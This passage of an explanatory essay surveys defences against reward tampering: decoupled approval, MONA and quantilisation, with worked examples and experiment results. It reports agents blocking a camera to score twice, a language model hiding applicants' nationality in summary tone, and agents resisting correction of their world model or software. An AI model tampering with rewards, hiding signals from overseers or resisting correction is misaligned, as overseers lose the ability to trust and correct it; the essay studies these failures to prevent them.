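The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so 6% is probably about how often an agent moves them by accident. The agent trained with a detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which often escaped detection. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%.

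Much of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. The supervisor's rating already takes later consequences into account, so these agents learn to maximise only the next rating and have no reason to set up future tampering. They tampered mainly when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and a person might find it much harder to rate actions that the agent never takes.

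Decoupling also gives some protection against outsiders. An outsider who adds 10 to every rating doesn't change which action looks better. But an outsider who can see the questions could add 2 only when the agent asks about tampering, which would then look better than work. An agent's own action might also raise only the ratings for that action, and Uesato and colleagues consider assuming otherwise too strong for many real situations. Outsiders are likely to be the greater problem because they can deliberately choose which ratings to change.

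### Training that looks one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which trains an agent to maximise only the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

In one experiment, an agent in a small grid gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

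Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so it benefits only an agent that learns from later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this strategy, but MONA did not. The more steps ahead the training took into account, the more likely the agent was to block the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the contrast from the published results, with a tampering rate of 91.5% for ordinary training and zero for MONA. It also reports small pilot runs with overseers that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these, the agent still never tampered, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. The main difficulty is therefore giving the agent good enough guidance.

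The overseer also must not base its approval on what happened after the action. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used the summaries to decide who should get a loan. Ordinary training taught it to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signals returned when approval came from having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring that decision.

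MONA doesn't stop tampering that earns reward in a single step. If one command trips the van's receiver fault and immediately earns the point, short-sighted training will reward that command. The agent also has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance in some cases, because an agent can't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for early-2025 systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

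MONA has one advantage against outsiders, since faking a picture of a delivered parcel can't change approval that the overseer gave before the delivery. But an outsider can still falsify the immediate reward or mislead the overseer about the current situation. Short-sighted training also weakens the agent's reason to guard sensors. The benefit usually comes later, so a MONA agent will learn to guard them only if the overseer approves.

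### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't tell which readings are false can still use *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among good options. In the 2017 theory of corrupt rewards by Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, then picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, and one worthless state has a false reading of 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that high true rewards are common. For example, at least 10% of states are worth more than 0.9, and at least 1% are worth more than 0.99. If δ is 0.968, about 32 states are on the list. The agent has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of picking the worthless one, and otherwise gets at least 0.968 per step. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94.

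More generally, let |*S*| be the number of states and *q* the maximum number that are corrupt. Raising δ guarantees a better reward from the honest states, but may shorten the list and so make a corrupt choice more likely. Everitt and colleagues show that the best guarantee comes from setting δ to 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|). The agent's long-run regret per step is then at most

1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))²

This is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt. Under the same assumptions, an agent that always chooses the highest reading can have a regret of almost 1.

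They also tested a quantiliser in their small grid, where one worthless tile appears to be the best:

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which chooses randomly but favours actions that look better | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser with δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantiliser earned almost the same observed reward as Q-learning but over 80 times as much true reward. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32 over 100 runs, because an agent that picks the worthless tile stays there. Randomness alone is not enough. Softmax also chose randomly, but among actions instead of final destinations, and it spent most of its time on the worthless tile.

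Everitt and colleagues explain the benefit by analogy with Quicksort, a sorting method that is very slow on certain lists. If the program shuffles each list first, nobody can prepare one that is sure to slow it down. Similarly, an outsider who must choose the false readings in advance can't know which state a quantiliser will pick.

The proof doesn't cover an outsider who waits for the agent to choose. If the agent stays where it is, falsifying the reading afterwards does no harm, because the state is as valuable as before. But a practical agent would probably choose again if its reward fell to zero. The outsider could then falsify the reading of every good state the agent picks, and restore it once the agent leaves. With 32 states on the list, the agent would reach the worthless one after about 32 choices on average. The outsider would not interfere there, so the agent would see a reward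 of 1 and stay.

Only two readings would be false at a time, but the agent would end up with a true reward of zero. The bound therefore fails for an agent that reconsiders its choice. It also fails if the outsider can make the chosen state itself worthless, whether or not the agent reconsiders.

Quantilisation works against self-tampering only while opportunities to tamper are rare among the options that look good. A more capable agent may find more of these opportunities, and if 25% of states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.75. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that designers may not know how much risk to accept, and that a less cautious setting can appear to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no special reason to keep quantilising if it can rewrite itself or build other agents.

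### When the agent protects its sensors too well

Computing utility from the world model gives an agent the clearest reason to resist outsiders, but the same reason can bring it into conflict with its owner. In Hibbard's switch example, an accurate sensor is worth 0.375 points per step more than no sensor, so the agent would give up some points to guard it. But its utility depends on what it can find out about the switch, regardless of who removes the sensor or why, so it would lose the same 0.375 points if its owner removed the sensor for a good reason, such as to protect somebody's privacy.

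An agent that values information may also get it in ways people don't want. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that learns its goal from a user might forcefully interrogate the user. A delivery van built to seek more certainty about its success might phone the customer repeatedly, or keep filming the house after delivering the parcel.

The agent may also resist changes to its software. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) finds that agents resist modification if they judge the future by their current utility function and foresee how their future selves will act. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents with belief-based rewards. If such an agent expects a new world model to change its later choices, it may try to keep the old one, even when its designers want to correct a mistake.

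Designers can avoid this by making the agent plan as if its current world model would guide all its future actions. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, the agent then has no reason to influence which model it will have later, but it also has no reason to stop an outsider from replacing the model. In the related case of changes to the reward function, they say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

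An owner who fears outsiders needs an agent that keeps intruders from changing its sensors and software but lets the owner change them. None of these remedies lets the agent distinguish an intruder's changes from the owner's. It would still need something like a signature on each authorised change, and a signature-checking mechanism that neither an intruder nor the agent can alter.
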